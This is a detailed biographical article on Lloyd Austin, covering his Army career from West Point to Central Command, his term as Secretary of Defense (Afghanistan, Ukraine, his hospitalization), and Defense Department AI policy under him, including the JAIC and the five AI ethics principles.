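# Lloyd Austin: His Career from West Point to Secretary of Defense, and AI Policy Under Him

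## Army career from West Point to Central Command, 1975–2016

Lloyd J. Austin III (born 1953) is a retired US Army general who served as Secretary of Defense, the civilian head of the US Department of Defense, from January 2021 to January 2025. He was the first Black American in the post. Before that, he trained as an infantry officer and spent 41 years in the Army, holding senior posts in most phases of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2003 onward. While he was secretary, the department reissued its policy on autonomous weapons and set up a central office for artificial intelligence (AI).

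### Command levels

The Army groups smaller units into larger ones. A battalion has several hundred soldiers under a lieutenant colonel. Several battalions form a brigade of a few thousand under a colonel, and several brigades form a division of 10,000 or more under a two-star major general. A corps, under a three-star lieutenant general, directs two or more divisions. In wartime, a theater commander, usually a four-star general, is over the corps and is responsible for the whole war in a country or region.

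A combatant command is a joint headquarters that directs US forces from all services in one region or for one function. Central Command (CENTCOM), where Austin served twice, is based in Tampa, Florida, and covers the Middle East and parts of Central and South Asia. Orders pass from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders. As head of CENTCOM, Austin therefore worked directly for the secretary. He later took that job himself, but needed a waiver from Congress because he had left the Army too recently. The service chiefs, such as the Army's Chief of Staff, raise and equip forces but do not direct them in war. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, runs its daily management and takes over the secretary's duties when needed.

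### Early career, 1975–2001

Austin grew up in Thomasville, Georgia, and graduated from the United States Military Academy at West Point in June 1975 as an infantry second lieutenant. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Lloyd J. Austin III*, he planned to serve five years and then go to law school. The Army sent him to West Germany, where he led a rifle platoon and a scout platoon in the 3rd Infantry Division. He then commanded a company in the 82nd Airborne Division, the parachute division at Fort Bragg, North Carolina.

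Austin spent several years of the 1980s away from combat units. He worked in Army recruiting in Indianapolis, earned a master's degree in counselor education at Auburn University in 1986, and returned to West Point as a tactical officer in charge of a company of cadets. After staff college he joined the 10th Mountain Division at Fort Drum, New York, where he served as operations officer and then executive officer of a battalion, and later as executive officer of a brigade.

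In 1993 he went back to the 82nd Airborne to command a battalion. He became the division's operations officer, the first Black officer in that job, and led its 3rd Brigade from 1997 to 1999. He then went to the Pentagon as chief of the Joint Operations Division on the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the president's senior military adviser.

### Iraq and Afghanistan, 2003–2010

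Austin returned to the 3rd Infantry Division in July 2001 as assistant division commander for maneuver, according to CENTCOM's official biography, *Lloyd J. Austin III*. In March 2003 the division led the invasion of Iraq. Austin travelled the 500 miles from Kuwait to Baghdad in his command vehicle, and the division took the city's international airport and then the city itself. The Army gave him the Silver Star, its third-highest award for valor, for his part in the invasion.

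From September 2003 to August 2005 Austin commanded the 10th Mountain Division, and during that time he also headed Combined Joint Task Force 180 in Afghanistan. He then spent a year as Central Command's chief of staff. In December 2006 he took over XVIII Airborne Corps, and from February 2008 to April 2009 he led Multi-National Corps–Iraq. In that post he was the second-ranking commander in Iraq and had about 152,000 US and coalition troops under him. The extra forces that President George W. Bush had sent in the "surge" of 2007 were leaving at the time, so much of the work was reducing the force without giving up what it had gained.

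Austin was Director of the Joint Staff from August 2009 to August 2010. Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had chosen him for the job. The director does not command troops, but the position put Austin in daily contact with the Defense Department's leaders, and he later credited it with making his name known.

Austin was the first Black officer to command a corps in combat, lead a whole theater of war, serve as the Army's Vice Chief of Staff and head Central Command. Accounts differ on his division command. The Encyclopedia of Alabama calls him the first Black commander of an infantry division in combat and names the Third, but both CENTCOM's biography and the Department of Defense's *Lloyd J. Austin III* list him only as an assistant commander there. The error may come from looser official wording, as DoDEA's *Lloyd J. Austin III*, from the department's school system,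 credits his Silver Star to his "leadership" of the 3rd Infantry Division. Austin commanded the 10th Mountain Division, so the claim about combat command can only apply to his time in Afghanistan. KEYT's *Lloyd Austin Fast Facts* drops the words "in combat" and wrongly makes him the first African American to command any Army division, although Frederic Davison took command of the 8th Infantry Division in 1972.

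### The withdrawal from Iraq, 2010–2011

On 1 September 2010 Austin received his fourth star in Baghdad and took command of United States Forces–Iraq, the theater headquarters. The combat mission had just ended, and about 50,000 troops remained to train and advise Iraqi forces. A 2008 security agreement required all of them to leave by 31 December 2011. Austin opposed a total withdrawal and wanted to keep about 10,000 troops in Iraq after that date. He approved staff planning for as many as 20,000.

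The two governments did not reach an agreement, and the reasons are still in dispute. *Ending the U.S. War in Iraq*, a 2013 history of the withdrawal by the research institute RAND, emphasizes legal immunity. Washington would leave troops behind only if Iraq protected them from prosecution in its courts. The Iraqi public overwhelmingly wanted the Americans gone, and many Iraqi leaders publicly opposed a longer stay while privately telling US officials that they hoped for one. In August 2011 every major faction except the Sadrists accepted a training mission in principle but refused the immunities. On 21 October President Barack Obama announced that the remaining troops would come home by the end of the year.

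Senator John McCain blamed Washington instead. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Military Operations* (2015), he reminded Austin of a meeting they had both attended. McCain said that Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki had offered there to keep a residual force if other Iraqi leaders agreed, but that the administration never followed through with the troops. McCain gave the floor to a colleague before Austin could answer. The two accounts are largely compatible. RAND also found that neither government had a clear position on a follow-on force when planning began in 2009 and 2010, so immunity may have been only the last of several obstacles.

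Because of the uncertainty, Austin's staff had to plan for two outcomes. To keep the president's options open, the command kept the units, bases and equipment that a smaller force would need. In July 2011 Austin said that he was not pressing the Iraqis to ask for help, only telling them that an early request would save the cost of dismantling and rebuilding. The decision date slipped from June to 15 October, the last day on which a full withdrawal by New Year was still physically possible. Planners used the term "waterfall" for the sudden departure that replaced the gradual one they had expected.

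The move itself went well. The command closed more than 50 bases and shipped out 1.8 million pieces of equipment in over 20,000 truckloads. About 50,000 troops and more than 56,000 contractors had to leave as well. As each battalion left for Kuwait, engineers cleared the road ahead, the units still holding the ground along the route escorted it, and attack helicopters flew overhead. Twenty-four battalions left this way, the first on 6 October. A roadside bomb on 14 November caused the only death. The last convoy crossed the border on 18 December.

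RAND wrote its history for Austin's command, which opened its files to the researchers, and a general from the command's staff reviewed the text before publication. The account is still critical in places. In *Smooth Transitions?*, a shorter summary of the same research, Brennan, Ries and colleagues (2013) praise Austin and the US ambassador, James Jeffrey, for making all key decisions together. They also fault the campaign plan because nobody scaled back its optimistic goals to fit the time left, and they suggest that a slower exit might have reduced the power vacuum that Maliki used against his rivals. One day after the last soldier left, Iraqi authorities issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice president, Tariq al-Hashimi, and Sunni leaders began a boycott of the country's political institutions.

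### Vice Chief of Staff, 2012–2013

Austin next served in Washington as the Army's second-ranking officer. Accounts differ on whether he started on 31 January or 8 February 2012; both official biographies give the earlier date. He held the post until March 2013.

The Vice Chief runs the Army's headquarters staff and budget from day to day. Austin gave much of his attention to two problems left over from the wars. Under his direction, the Army took steps to reduce suicide among soldiers. He also pushed for greater awareness and better treatment of traumatic brain injury and post-traumatic stress, which the Army called the "invisible wounds" of war. His fourteen months in the post were a short time in which to change either problem. Unlike his field commands, the post gave him experience of running a large institution in peacetime conditions, with a budget to defend and a workforce to look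 after.

### Central Command and Islamic State, 2013–2016

Austin took over Central Command from General James Mattis of the Marine Corps on 22 March 2013. Its region covered 20 countries. During his three years in command, the region went through a change of power in Egypt, civil war in Yemen and the continuing war in Afghanistan. His largest task began in June 2014, when the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL, also called ISIS) captured Mosul, one of Iraq's biggest cities. American aircraft began striking the group in Iraq that August.

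Austin's campaign plan relied on local troops for ground combat. Coalition aircraft and advisers would help Iraqi forces stop ISIL's advance and then retake territory, while neighboring states would get help securing their borders. In Syria, where the United States had no government to work with, a program would train and equip moderate rebels as a partner force. The plan gave priority to Iraq. Austin told the Senate committee that Iraq had a government and some usable forces, and that strikes in Syria were meant to support the campaign in Iraq.

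The coalition carried out more than 8,000 airstrikes in the first year, but by September 2015 the results were mixed. Iraqi forces had retaken Tikrit, and Kurdish and Arab fighters had taken back more than 17,000 square kilometers of northeastern Syria. But ISIL still held Mosul and had captured Ramadi in May. When Austin told the committee on 16 September that the campaign was making progress, McCain replied that he had never heard such testimony in nearly 30 years, and noted that General Martin Dempsey, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had just called the fight "tactically stalemated". Austin conceded that neither side had made dramatic gains, and said it would take years to defeat ISIL and restore stability. He also advised against a buffer zone for Syrian refugees because he saw no ground force available to protect one.

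His timetable proved more accurate than his description of the situation at the time. Iraqi forces regained Ramadi in December 2015 and Mosul in July 2017, and by the end of 2017 ISIL held no territory in Iraq. Most of this happened after Austin left, but the campaign used the same combination of local troops and coalition air power.

### The Syrian training program

The Syrian part of the plan failed, and the September hearing is mainly remembered for that failure. Congress had authorized the program in December 2014, and training began the following spring. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. commander says only 4 or 5 Pentagon-trained fighters in Syria* (2015) reported that the aim was to train and arm 5,400 opposition fighters that year, at a cost of $500 million. The first group had 54 fighters, and VOA reported that an al-Qaeda affiliate attacked many of them soon after they entered Syria.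 When Senator Deb Fischer asked Austin at the hearing how many trained fighters remained, he said "four or five."

Christine Wormuth, the under secretary for policy, added that another 100 to 120 were in training. Senator Kelly Ayotte called the number in the field a joke, and Senator Jeff Sessions called the program a total failure. Senator Claire McCaskill asked why the department was requesting $600 million more for the next year.

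Witnesses and senators offered several explanations. US law required the department to screen recruits for extremist ties, and Wormuth said the strict screening had kept numbers down. McCain accepted that but thought far more damage came from letting recruits fight only ISIL and not Bashar al-Assad's government, which had killed many more Syrians. Austin agreed that the fighters should have gone back in larger groups that could protect themselves.

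Austin's main defense was that the campaign did not depend on the trainees. He said American special operations forces had not waited for the program and had worked from the outset with the YPG, a Syrian Kurdish militia with tens of thousands of fighters. That was a fair point, and Kurdish-led forces took Raqqa, ISIL's capital in Syria, in 2017. But it does not explain why a program designed for thousands produced a handful. Immediately after the hearing, the department's press secretary said the effort had fallen short of expectations but would continue, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Syrian Train-Equip Program to Continue*. In October 2015 the department stopped training new units and began equipping groups already in the fight.

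### The dispute over intelligence

At the hearing, McCain also raised allegations about Central Command's intelligence directorate. In May 2015 an analyst at the command had complained that the directorate's leaders were forcing a false story on their staff, in which Iraqi forces were doing well and ISIL was struggling. Analysts said that drafts describing Iraqi troops as retreating came back saying they had withdrawn, and that "slow" became "deliberate". The complaints were about three intelligence officials, not Austin, but the directorate was part of his headquarters and he was the main reader of its work. Austin declined to discuss the allegations while the inquiry was open and promised to protect the whistleblowers.

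The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) cleared the officials of the most serious allegations. Investigators interviewed 120 witnesses and compared the first and final drafts of 140 randomly selected intelligence reports. They found no falsified intelligence, no systematic or intentional distortion, and no misconduct. Austin told them he knew of nobody trying to "downplay or rosy up intelligence", and that a report saying Iraqi troops had fled would not have troubled him.

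The same investigation found many problems with how the directorate worked. Acting Inspector General Glenn Fine told Congress in *Department of Defense Office of Inspector General Report of Investigation on Allegations* (2017) that almost half of the analysts who gave investigators an opinion thought their leaders were skewing intelligence. The edits showed no statistically significant slant over the whole period, but between October 2014 and January 2015 the sample contained more changes that made ISIL look weaker and fewer that made it look stronger. Fine blamed poor communication and unclear rules, and said the directorate's leaders had been too slow to deal with the distrust.

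The House Joint Task Force (2016), three Republican members of Congress who investigated the same complaint, was harsher. It found that the command's intelligence was consistently more optimistic than its senior analysts' own judgment and typically more optimistic than events warranted. It made the same criticism of the command's press releases and testimony to Congress, which concerns Austin more directly. The task force had less evidence, since it interviewed only five analysts and did not receive all the documents it requested. But the two findings can both be true, because the task force's was about tone and the inspector general's was mainly about intent. Some of the outside intelligence officials who spoke to Fine's team had also found the command's reports somewhat rosier than their own.

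Austin handed Central Command to General Joseph Votel on 30 March 2016 and retired from the Army on 5 April. The inspector general did not report until 31 January 2017.

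## Confirmation and four years as Secretary of Defense, 2021–2025

### Company boards, 2016–2020

Austin went almost directly from the Army to the defense industry. In April 2016 he joined the board of United Technologies, which owned the jet-engine maker Pratt & Whitney. When that company merged with Raytheon in April 2020, he became a director of the combined firm, Raytheon Technologies, one of the largest US defense contractors. He also sat on the boards of the steelmaker Nucor and the hospital company Tenet Healthcare, and was a partner in the investment firm Pine Island Capital.

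The trade publication Inside Defense reported that Austin earned $380,000 as a director for 2016 and between $336,000 and $351,000 for each of the next three years. This is consistent with BloombergQuint's *Board Job Likely Bars Biden Pentagon Chief From Some Arms Deals*, which cited company records for a total of $1.4 million in cash and stock. He still owned shares when President-elect Joe Biden chose him in December 2020. According to BloombergQuint's *Biden Defense Pick to Get Up to $1.7 Million From Raytheon Role*, he would receive at least $750,000 when he sold them.

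Austin promised to sell the shares within 90 days of his confirmation and to stay out of decisions involving Raytheon for one year. This recusal could have covered some decisions on the F-35 fighter, the most expensive US weapons program, because Raytheon's Pratt & Whitney makes its engines. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted a longer recusal, and at his confirmation hearing on 19 January 2021 Austin agreed to four years, which he noted was more than the law required (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *In Response to Senator Warren's Questions*, 2021). He did not rule out asking for an exemption, but said he would look for alternatives first. He also told Warren that he did not intend to become a lobbyist or join a defense contractor's board after leaving office.

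### The seven-year rule and the waiver

Austin had been out of the Army for less than five years, and the law required seven. The rule dates from the National Security Act of 1947, which put the armed services under one secretary. The House wanted to exclude anyone who had ever held a regular officer's commission, and the two chambers settled on a ten-year gap. Congress left no record of its exact reasons, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense* (2021) infers from the debates that members wanted to keep any one service from dominating the new department and to preserve civilian control of the military. The generals of the Second World War were also famous enough to overshadow most elected politicians. Congress shortened the gap to seven years in a law for the 2008 fiscal year.

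Before Austin, Congress had made two exceptions. The first was in 1950, when President Harry Truman asked it to let General George Marshall take over during the Korean War. Congress agreed, but added a non-binding statement that no military man should hold the post after Marshall. Marshall told senators that as a young lieutenant he had thought the Army would get nowhere without a soldier as Secretary of War, but that experience had convinced him of the opposite. The second was for the retired Marine general James Mattis in 2017.

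Much of the objection in 2021 was that a second waiver in four years would make the exception routine. Kathleen Hicks, who later became Austin's deputy, had warned at a Senate hearing on the Mattis waiver that if presidents regularly picked recently retired officers, serving officers would have more reason to speak and act politically, and civilians would start looking into their political views. The historian Eliot Cohen said at the same hearing that a career in uniform can narrow a person's outlook, and that a former general might favor the Joint Chiefs over the civilian staff. Critics could also cite Mattis's record, because some observers thought he had relied too much on military colleagues and had handed civilian policy work to the Joint Staff. Senator Elizabeth Warren said a week before Austin's hearing that she would oppose the waiver, according to her office's *At SASC Hearing, Senator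 Warren Highlights the Importance of Civilian Control* (2021).

Austin's supporters answered these points at his 19 January hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Conduct a Confirmation Hearing on the Expected Nomination* (2021). Senator Dan Sullivan, a Republican who had served under Austin at Central Command, argued that the greater problem was a lack of military experience in government. Nobody else nominated to Biden's national security team had served in uniform. Leon Panetta, secretary during the 2011 withdrawal from Iraq, said Austin had faithfully carried out the plan set by civilian leaders. Austin had wanted to keep troops there, so this was a good example of obedience, but it had less bearing on Cohen's concern about whose advice a former general would listen to once he was in charge.

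Austin said he respected senators' reservations and promised to include the under secretary for policy, a civilian, in his most important meetings. He told Senator Jack Reed that the secretary's civilian staff had to keep "primacy in terms of crafting strategy and policy" over the Joint Staff. Other supporters pointed to the lack of Black leaders at the top of the department.

On 21 January the House approved the waiver by 326 votes to 78 and the Senate by 69 to 27. The Senate confirmed Austin the next day by 93 to 2, with only the Republicans Josh Hawley and Mike Lee against. Most of the senators who had opposed the waiver voted to confirm him.

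### China and AUKUS

Austin told the committee that the department had to focus on Asia and called China "a pacing challenge", meaning the rival against which the department should measure its plans and progress. The phrase became central to his 2022 National Defense Strategy, which ranked China ahead of Russia, the "acute threat". The rivalry with China also framed his technology policy. At the hearing the committee's chairman, James Inhofe, complained that the US military had lost some of its technological lead, and Reed listed AI first among the technologies the department should concentrate on. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership under which Australia will acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines and the three countries develop military technology together, including AI, autonomous systems and quantum technology.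 The submarines will take decades to deliver in full, so the submarine plan, the main part of the agreement, can't be judged by the end of Austin's term.

### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

When Austin took office, about 2,500 US troops remained in Afghanistan. The Trump administration had agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 that all US troops would leave by 1 May 2021. Biden decided in April to complete the withdrawal and later set 31 August as the final date. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, when the United States still had an embassy there and thousands of citizens and Afghan allies to evacuate.

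Austin sent troops back to hold Kabul's airport, and in 17 days the military flew out more than 124,000 people. It had planned for 70,000 to 80,000. On 26 August a suicide bomber at the airport's Abbey Gate killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. The last American aircraft left on 30 August.

The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Austin on 28 September, along with General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command. Both generals said they believed the United States should have kept about 2,500 troops in Afghanistan. Biden had told a television interviewer in August that he could not recall any such advice. Austin confirmed that the president had received and considered the commanders' views, but did not disclose his own recommendation. In *Peril*, a book published that month, the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert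 Costa reported that Austin had at one point suggested withdrawing in stages to keep some bargaining power with the Taliban.

Austin still defended the decision, arguing that a force of 2,500 would have had to fight the Taliban again after the agreed date and would have needed reinforcements. Senators also asked why the military had given up Bagram, the large air base north of Kabul, in early July. Austin replied that holding it would have taken as many as 5,000 troops and done little to protect the embassy, some 30 miles away. His answer was reasonable for the mission in July, which was to keep the embassy open and did not include a mass evacuation from Kabul.

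The planning had assumed that the Afghan army would hold out longer, and Austin accepted fault for that. He told the committee that the army's collapse had surprised everyone. He said the department had not understood how corrupt the Afghan senior ranks were, or how badly the 2020 agreement had damaged the soldiers' morale. Austin had spent years in senior posts dealing with the war, so the admission applied to his own record as well as the department's.

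### The Kabul drone strike and the civilian-harm plan

Three days after the Abbey Gate bombing, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a Kabul courtyard. The military had followed the car for about eight hours and believed the driver was preparing another attack on the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers that analysts took for explosives most likely held water. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Milley at first called it a "righteous strike". On 17 September McKenzie acknowledged the mistake, and Austin apologized and ordered a review.

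The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported in November that the strike had broken no law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, in which analysts read new observations as support for what they already believed. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. In December Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish no one. Steven Kwon, who headed the aid group, called the decision shocking. The department answered that the process had failed and that no individual had been negligent enough to discipline.

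In January 2022 Austin gave his staff 90 days to write a plan for reducing civilian harm, and the department published it that August. The plan set up a center to study the subject, placed specialists in the combatant commands, and required a common system for recording and investigating reports of casualties. To address the error in the Kabul strike, it also assigned staff to challenge the assumptions behind planned strikes. Austin approved a permanent policy along the same lines in December 2023.

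Human rights groups generally welcomed the plan but criticized it for not committing to reopen earlier cases. The plan depended on later secretaries keeping the staff in place. In March 2025 news organizations reported that the department, by then under Pete Hegseth, was moving to close the offices that carried it out.

### The Ukraine Defense Contact Group

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and on 26 April Austin brought defense ministers and officials from about 40 countries to Ramstein, a US air base in Germany. The meeting became the Ukraine Defense Contact Group, which grew to roughly 50 countries. Austin chaired it until he left office. The group had no budget or forces of its own. At each meeting Ukraine presented its most urgent needs, and members said what they could send from their stocks or buy from manufacturers, and what training they could provide. Smaller "capability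 coalitions" later took on areas such as artillery, air defense and drones, each led by one or more countries.

By the Ukraine Defense Contact Group's 25th meeting under Austin, on 9 January 2025, its members had committed more than $126 billion in military aid, about $66 billion of it from the United States. The aid helped Ukraine survive as an independent state and retake a good deal of territory in 2022, but Ukraine could not drive the Russians out, and its 2023 counteroffensive largely failed.

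Ukraine's supporters in Congress, among them the Republican senator Roger Wicker, complained that the administration was too slow to send weapons. It hesitated for months over Abrams tanks, long-range missiles and F-16 fighters before agreeing to each. Austin usually replied that no single weapon would decide the war, and that Ukraine needed crews, spare parts and maintenance as much as the equipment. He was right about the logistics, but they do not fully explain the delays, since training could have started before the political decision to send the weapons. The administration was also wary of provoking a wider war with Russia, and the most important choices were Biden's to make. Austin's own contribution was mainly the Ukraine Defense Contact Group, which gave dozens of governments a regular occasion to make pledges in front of one another. It continued after he left office, and Britain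 took over as chair in February 2025.

### The handover of authority in 2024

Because the secretary is part of the military chain of command, someone must hold the office's authority at all times. In the winter of 2023–24, that authority passed from Austin to his deputy, Hicks, three times. The first two times, the people who needed to know did not find out in time.

The fullest account of Austin's hospitalizations is in the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Responsibilities and Actions* (2025). Austin had surgery for prostate cancer on 22 December 2023 and transferred certain authorities to Hicks for about 36 hours without telling her why. On 1 January complications sent him back to hospital. The next afternoon he moved to an intensive care unit where he would have no secure communications, and Hicks again received some of his authorities. She did not learn that he was in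 hospital until 4 January, and she held the authorities until the evening of 5 January. Neither she nor the rest of the department understood that the transfer legally made her acting Secretary of Defense.

Biden and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, did not learn of Austin's hospital stay until 4 January. Department policy required a telephone call to the White House Situation Room within minutes and a formal report within three hours. The law also required immediate notice to Congress, which did not arrive until 11 January. Myers (2024), in *Austin’s chief of staff failed to tell anyone about hospitalization*, traced part of the delay to Austin's own office. A lack of clear procedure was another cause, and Myers (2024), in *Confusion, lack of policy led to Austin’s hospitalization secret*, reported that the department was writing new rules for leaders' absences.

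Austin's wish for privacy also played a part. At a press conference on 1 February, he said his "first instinct" had been to keep the diagnosis private (Myers, 2024, *Austin admits he wanted to keep his cancer diagnosis secret*). He apologized, took full responsibility, and said he should have told the president. Some members of both parties had called for him to resign. Biden agreed that his silence was a lapse in judgment but kept him on. An internal review found no sign of ill intent.

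Austin insisted throughout that there had been no gap in command, but the inspector general's findings do not support all of his account. On 29 February he told the House Armed Services Committee that he had transferred authority in good time and that only the notification had failed. On 6 and 8 January, after resuming his authorities, Austin had procedures under moderate sedation. Each time, his doctors advised him to avoid activities requiring unimpaired judgment for 24 hours, but investigators found no evidence that he considered transferring his authorities again. When he returned to hospital on 11 February, he handed over authority several hours later than the inspector general thought prudent. Austin testified that he believed he had done it before leaving home.

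The DoD Office of Inspector General found no harm to operations but concluded in January 2025 that the risks to national defense had been "increased unnecessarily". By then the department had issued a directive on handing over the secretary's duties. The inspector general called it a significant improvement but said it left key terms undefined and gave no objective test for when a transfer was needed. Austin accepted all 20 of the office's recommendations on 3 January 2025, less than three weeks before he left the Pentagon.

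### Work since January 2025

Austin left office with Biden on 20 January 2025. In June he launched Clarion Strategies, a Washington advisory firm. The Milken Institute's *Lloyd Austin*, a speaker biography, lists him as the firm's co-founder and chief executive. His colleagues include Ely Ratner, who had run the Defense Department's policy on the Indo-Pacific, former Secretary of Veterans Affairs Denis McDonough, and former ambassador to NATO Julianne Smith. In a pitch to clients that Politico obtained, the firm offered guidance on the war in Ukraine, shifts in trade, and defense technology such as AI and unmanned systems.

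Warren and the Republican senator Rick Scott wrote to Austin at the end of June to ask how this was consistent with his 2021 promise not to lobby. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Bipartisan Warren, Scott (Fla.) Letter Questions Biden Defense Secretary’s Decision* (2025) accused him of using a loophole by working as an adviser instead of a registered lobbyist. The senators asked whether his clients held defense contracts and whether he would work for foreign governments.

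By law, former senior officials may not lobby their old agency for one or two years, but they may advise companies that do. Biden had restricted such advisory work for his appointees by executive order, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bidenites make soft landing in heart of lucrative war industry*, an article strongly critical of the firm. Running an advisory company does not by itself break what Austin told Warren about lobbying and board seats. But he also promised her that he would pay attention to appearances so that the public would have no reason to question his impartiality, and selling advice on defense technology makes that promise harder to keep.

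## What Austin said and decided about military AI

### What he inherited in January 2021

When Austin took office, the Department of Defense already had a central AI office and a set of AI ethics principles, both from the Trump administration. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan had set up the office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), in June 2018. The services each had their own AI projects, and the JAIC's job was to help them share data and software and to spread what worked. Its early projects included software that predicted when helicopter parts would fail and a system for mapping wildfires from aerial video.

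The JAIC first reported to the department's chief information officer. The defense policy law for 2021 moved it directly under the deputy secretary, which experts took as a sign that Congress and the department understood the technology's importance, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon No. 2 pick wants metrics to judge AI progress* (2021). The move also meant the JAIC would report to Hicks, and through her to Austin.

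Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, based on a draft by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers:

- Responsible: people must use appropriate judgment and care when they build, deploy and use AI, and they remain answerable for it.
- Equitable: the department must take deliberate steps to limit unintended bias, for example in a recognition system that makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others.
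- Traceable: the people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their task, and auditors must be able to check its data, design and methods.
- Reliable: each system must have an explicit, well-defined use, and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness for that use throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers must design systems so that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

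The principles cover office software as well as weapons, which helps explain why they are so general. Officials have to decide for themselves what level of judgment is "appropriate", and no principle requires a person to approve each attack.

In March 2021, a few weeks into Austin's term, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) issued its final report. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission urged the military and the intelligence agencies to become "AI-ready" by 2025. Federal News Network reported that this meant faster funding for AI research and a workforce that knew more about technology. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted the United States to declare publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

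### Written answers to the Senate

Like other nominees for secretary, Austin had answered a long questionnaire before his hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lloyd J. Austin* (2021). He mentioned AI several times in his answers, usually in a list of promising technologies. He wrote that faster investment in AI and machine learning would increase the combat potential of a force that had shrunk over 30 years. He expected AI, robotics and autonomy to play a growing part in the Army, partly by helping it share information with the other services.

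Austin's answer on testing was the most relevant to safety. When the committee asked where the department needed new ways to test equipment, he listed autonomous and AI-based systems, hypersonic weapons, directed energy and software among the areas to assess. He promised a thorough review of the department's test facilities and staff. The "reliable" principle depends on such work, because nobody can show that a system is safe for its intended use without the means to test it.

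The committee also listed ten technologies, including AI, that the department considered essential, and asked what obstacles they faced. Austin thought the main difficulty was getting new technology from the laboratory to the troops while still paying to maintain older equipment. He did not commit to an advisory board's proposal to spend 3% of the defense budget on science and technology, but offered to have his staff draw up a funding strategy.

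Austin was more definite about his deputy's role, writing that the deputy secretary would be a "full partner" who ran the department's daily business and drove its budget cycle. Those duties include much of the work of adopting AI, so his plan, like the law on the JAIC, gave the deputy responsibility for AI.

### The speech of 13 July 2021

Austin's first significant policy speech as secretary, at Pearl Harbor on 30 April 2021, was about technology in general. According to The Japan Times (2021), he said that the next major war would look very different from the last ones and that US forces needed to "understand faster, decide faster and act faster". KVIA reported that he also said "galloping advances in technology" were changing the military's work on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

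He applied the same argument to AI on 13 July, at a conference that the NSCAI held in Washington. This speech is the best guide to his views on the subject. He called AI a "force multiplier" that would help the military make decisions "faster and more rigorously", as ExecutiveGov quoted him. He then connected it to the Joint Warfighting Concept, a plan for how the services would fight together, which he had approved that spring. Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To ‘Responsible AI’* gives the four areas in which he thought AI could play a critical role:

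- Joint fires: strikes that combine the weapons of several services.
- Joint All-Domain Command and Control: a network connecting the services' sensors and weapons, so that an Air Force radar, for example, could guide an Army missile.
- Contested logistics: moving fuel, ammunition and spare parts while an enemy attacks the supply lines.
- Information advantage: knowing more than the enemy, and knowing it sooner.

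All four involve more data than staff officers can sort through in time, which was the practical case for AI. Austin also made AI central to "integrated deterrence", his approach of discouraging an attack by combining technology, strategy and other strengths.

His other reason for moving fast was China, the department's "pacing challenge". Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that China intended to dominate AI globally by 2030. According to *Austin: AI Is Crucial for Military* (Losey, 2021), Austin said China planned to use AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. He said the United States would "compete to win" but would "do it the right way".

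The department had more than 600 AI efforts, significantly more than a year earlier. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's agency for long-term research, ran more than 60 programs that used AI, including some to find and repair weaknesses in computer security. Other projects looked for patterns in COVID-19 data or detected threats in the air. The number of projects is a weak measure of progress because it includes both small experiments and working systems.

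Austin described AI as a top technology priority when he asked Congress for $112 billion in research and development money for fiscal 2022, the department's largest such request up to then. That sum covered all military research, including aircraft, ships and missiles, and only part of it was for AI. The department planned to invest almost $1.5 billion in the JAIC to speed up AI adoption.

Austin spent part of the speech on obstacles inside the department. He said some troops came from homes full of modern electronics and worked all day on "virtually obsolete" laptops, and many new graduates would never consider working for the department. He wanted new career paths for technical staff and some technology training for every recruit. He also pointed to a new fund, the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, for getting inventions across the "Valley of Death", the gap between a successful prototype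 and a product the military buys. The department met several times a year with 15 allied and partner countries to work on common standards for military AI, and he expected the group to grow.

### The promise to disable misbehaving systems

The passage on ethics attracted the most attention. Austin listed the five principles and said the department would use AI for clearly defined purposes, would not tolerate unintended bias, and would "immediately adjust, improve, or even disable" any system that did not behave as intended. "We're not going to cut corners on safety, security, or ethics," he said.

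Little of this was new policy. The reference to defined purposes comes from the "reliable" principle, the rejection of bias from "equitable", and the power to disable a system from "governable". Hicks had reaffirmed all five of the department's AI ethics principles in a memo seven weeks earlier. The speech added Austin's public backing, which matters because the services can easily treat an ethics policy as optional.

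Losey pointed out that the principles contained no specific rules on using AI in weapons, and that senior officials had repeatedly rejected limits on AI decision-making, even in lethal action. The officials argued that restrictions could leave the United States behind rivals who accepted none. The department had a separate policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, but it did not ban them. Human Rights Watch and other groups had been campaigning for a ban since 2012.

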